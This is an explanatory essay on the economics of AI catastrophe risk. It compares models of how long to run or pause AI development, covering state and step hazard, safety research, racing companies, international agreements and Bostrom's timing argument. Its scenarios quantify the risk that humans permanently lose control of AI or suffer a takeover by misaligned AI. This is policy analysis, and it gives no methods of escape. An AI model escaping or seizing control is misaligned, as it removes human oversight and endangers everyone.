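There is still a good case for spending a lot under other reasonable assumptions. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At a 1% risk, caring about one future generation would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year. Caring only about the present generation would justify about 2%, if spending a year's GDP could achieve 99% of the possible reduction in risk. The effectiveness of spending matters as much as the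 size of the risk, and nobody has measured it. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York praised the boldness of Jones's paper but noted "huge uncertainty" about its parameters.

In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also conclude from ordinary cost-benefit analysis that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones adds a comparison with Covid-19, when the United States faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of GDP, though he doubts that 4% was the best amount.

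Spending on research that lowers the risk can also change how long to run AI. In the model in *The A.I. Dilemma*, lowering the yearly risk from 2% to 1% would raise the best duration from zero to 4.5 years with γ = 2, or to 40 years with log utility.

### State hazard and step hazard

In Jones's first model, each year of running AI is also a year of progress, so it makes no difference whether time or progress causes the danger. The cause matters a great deal once people can slow progress down. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state hazard from step hazard in 2014. State hazard adds up over time, since a model has more chances to do harm the longer it is in use, while step hazard depends on how far capability advances, whatever the speed.

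Suppose AI has four more levels to pass through. Each move to a new level adds 0.05 to the cumulative hazard (step hazard), and each month at any level adds 0.01 (state hazard). If AI spends three months at each level, step hazard totals 0.20 and state hazard 0.12, which gives a 27% chance of catastrophe. If it spends six months at each level, step hazard is still 0.20 but state hazard doubles to 0.24, and the chance rises to 36%.

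A pause stops step hazard for as long as it lasts, but state hazard continues. If development later resumes along the same path, all the step hazard is still to come, so the pause has only added risk. A temporary pause therefore makes people safer only if something improves in the meantime, such as knowledge of how to control AI. A permanent halt avoids the remaining step hazard, but state hazard keeps accumulating. In the example, if the danger ended with the last move, stopping at the first level would become more dangerous after 32 months than completing all four moves at three months each.

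### What a year's pause might buy

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built both hazards into a set of models in November 2026. They cover a period of rapid progress that begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when it surpasses top human experts at nearly everything. At each moment the hazard is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × exp(−S),

where F is the level of capability, h the state hazard, k the step hazard per unit of progress, and S the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves both hazards at every later level.

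Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk that humans lose control of AI for good, equivalent to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. The group also judges that a system of outside assessors and government limits would lower the risk to about 40%. Gan represents that system as a 12-month pause at the start, and calculates that each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard for the pause to lower the risk that much.

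After 12 months, 36% of the later hazard remains, so that hazard falls from 1.39 to 0.49. State hazard during the pause adds only 0.02, because the first model in the period is much less dangerous than the last. The total of 0.51 gives a risk of 40%. Gan assumed this 40% figure to fit the model, so it is not evidence that a pause would work. The next table uses the same formula for other pauses at the start, keeping the full-speed risk at 75%.

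| Length of pause | Safety research as fitted | Half as productive | No progress on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 6 months | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| 12 months | 40% | 57% | 76% |
| 24 months | 18% | 41% | 76% |
| 36 months | 8% | 29% | 77% |

The timing of the pause matters too. Another month of pausing lowers the total risk if it removes more later hazard than it adds in state hazard. At the start, a month removes about 0.12 of later hazard and adds 0.002 of state hazard. Just before the end, state hazard is about 0.6 a month, so pausing for another month would carry a more than 40% risk of catastrophe while removing almost no later hazard. With Gan's functions, pausing stops being worthwhile around month 16 of the 18. It would stay worthwhile for longer if safety research became more productive as models improved.

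Another way to gain safety knowledge, besides a pause, is to take computing power from customers, which leaves the timing of progress unchanged. Gan (2026) considers this option in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. If customers give up services worth about two months of normal use, with the largest cuts early on, the risk falls from 75% to 51%.

### Deadlines and rivals

In Gan's scenario, a rival country needs about a year to catch up with a leader that stops, so the leader can delay by at most 12 months. That deadline may conflict with a cap on risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a regulator wants to keep the hazard below about 0.05 a month. Without any safety knowledge, the last model's state hazard would be 57 times that limit. Bringing it down to the limit takes at least 17 months, even if all computing power goes to safety research. The leader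 has 30 months in total, but if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the cap and the deadline.

A developer may give up the least progress by doing safety research at the start, because computing power keeps growing. In Gan's scenario, it quadruples in a year. A developer that spent the first year entirely on safety could then follow the original path of progress a year late, using an eighth of its computing power instead of half and leaving the rest for more safety research. If research is 69% as productive as assumed, this plan stays within the cap and has an 8% risk of catastrophe.

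Competing companies are unlikely to choose such a plan by themselves. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each gain from finishing first and bear only part of the danger. In the model, they finish in 18 months, with a risk of 75%. A common limit that served their joint interest would extend the period to 69 months and lower the risk to 4%. If only one company slows down, the others slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit is lost.

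A pause agreed between two countries may also become harder to maintain the longer it lasts. Gan (2026) points out in *Agreements Have a Clock* that growing computing power lets a country that cheats catch up faster. In the paper's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause, but less than six months once the pause has lasted two years. The other country then has less time to respond, so preventing cheating takes more monitoring. In this example, the agreement stops being worth its cost after 19 months, or after 32 months if monitoring costs half as much.

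### Which results survive other numbers

The inputs to these models are judgments, as Gan says. Nobody has measured the hazard of losing control of AI, how it divides between state and step hazard, or how much a month of safety research lowers it. Gan notes that one group of forecasters put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, compared with 75% in the scenario.

Some results depend little on the full-speed risk. If that risk is 25% instead of 75%, the pause lowers it to 10%, because Gan assumes the same proportional cut in cumulative hazard. Taking computing power from customers lowers it to 14%. The minimum productivity of safety research stays at 57% of the fitted value if the regulator lowers the risk cap in proportion. A temporary pause without any safety progress adds risk whenever the state hazard is positive.

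Other results are more sensitive to the model's assumptions. If Gan removes competition for first place before making companies bear the full danger, competition explains over 90% of the difference in risk between racing and a common limit when the full-speed risk is 75%, but 69% when it is 25%. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, or the period lasts less than about 13 months, the model cannot reproduce the assumed race. Every benefit of waiting depends on the assumption that safety knowledge grows over time.

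### Passing quickly through a dangerous period

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster progress can lower the total risk. Their first reason is that if every level of technology is dangerous while it lasts (a state hazard), moving faster means spending less time at each. Jones's models leave this out because, in those models, people who stop running AI face no further danger of extinction.

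Their second reason is that richer societies will give up more for safety. In Jones's example with γ = 2, doubling consumption raises the value of a year of life from 6 to 13 years of consumption. Risk may therefore follow a Kuznets curve, rising at first as technology advances and later falling as people spend more on protection. Faster growth makes the safer period come sooner. In Jones's model, though, the same rise in the value of life is a reason to stop AI sooner.

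The 2025 version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". It also allows for step hazard, which it calls transition risk. Running the same experiments sooner does not change the total transition risk, as the paper explains in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). But if the hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation, faster growth increases that total.

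A small example shows how these effects combine. Let v be the number of levels that technology passes through each year. Suppose state hazard is 0.02 a year and experiments add 0.005v² a year. Each level takes 1/v years, so the cumulative hazard per level is

0.02/v + 0.005v.

The total risk is lowest at two levels a year, where it is 0.020. At one or four levels a year, it is 0.025. The safest speed is the square root of the ratio of the state hazard to the other coefficient. Quadrupling the state hazard therefore doubles the safest speed, and if the state hazard were zero, the safest speed would be zero.

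In Gan's models, slowing down is better mainly because safety knowledge accumulates with time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner favor speed because progress brings safer technology and the wealth to pay for it. Which is right for AI depends on whether safety research speeds up along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument is about accelerating all sectors, so it does not support speeding up AI capabilities while safety research continues at the same pace. In their model, extreme policy failures can also make acceleration more dangerous.

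### Timing for people now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a different case for speed. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might cure aging, and 170,000 people die every day without it. Bostrom compares the choice to risky heart surgery, where the patient may die on the operating table but will die before long without the operation.

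The simplest version compares life expectancies. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it with a probability x of killing everyone raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below 97%. If success only extended the remaining 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

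The 97% limit depends on counting a year of life in the distant future as much as one next year. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the same death rates give a limit of 44%. Jones's limit with γ = 2 is lower, at 29%, mainly because he assumes a much smaller fall in the death rate.

Bostrom then considers delaying launch while safety research lowers the risk. In the undiscounted version, 2.5% of people die each year before launch. At a 50% risk of catastrophe, waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 1.2 percentage points a year. The table gives the best delay for people now alive if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a constant proportion each year.

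| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The best delay is longest when progress is moderately slow. When progress is fast, a short wait is enough, and when it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to make up for the deaths that occur in the meantime. Discounting the future lengthens the best delay, since it reduces the value of centuries of extra life. But if life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can favor an earlier launch.

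Under many assumptions, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to the necessary capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment. This makes sense if safety research becomes much more productive once the finished system is available to study. Gan's fitted model assumes that this productivity stays constant, and a pause near the end is the most dangerous kind in that model. The advice also depends on developers keeping the system contained during the pause, so that the state hazard is low. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

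The paper drew strong objections. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the acceleration of AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* accepted the arithmetic but objected that the paper assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The commenter expected people to quote it as general support for acceleration despite these omissions. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse judging only by the interests of people now alive, but that it is worth working out what each part of a complicated moral view implies. He also says in his introduction to the LessWrong version that he left out the question of what timing would be best for humanity's long-term survival, and that an overall verdict would have to include it.

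The best delay is much longer from that standpoint. Suppose the only aim is for humanity to survive, a successful launch would make humanity safe, and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year. The expected loss from waiting a year is then that 0.1% instead of the 2.5% of people who die. If the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from about 9 years to 38, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to 0.9%.
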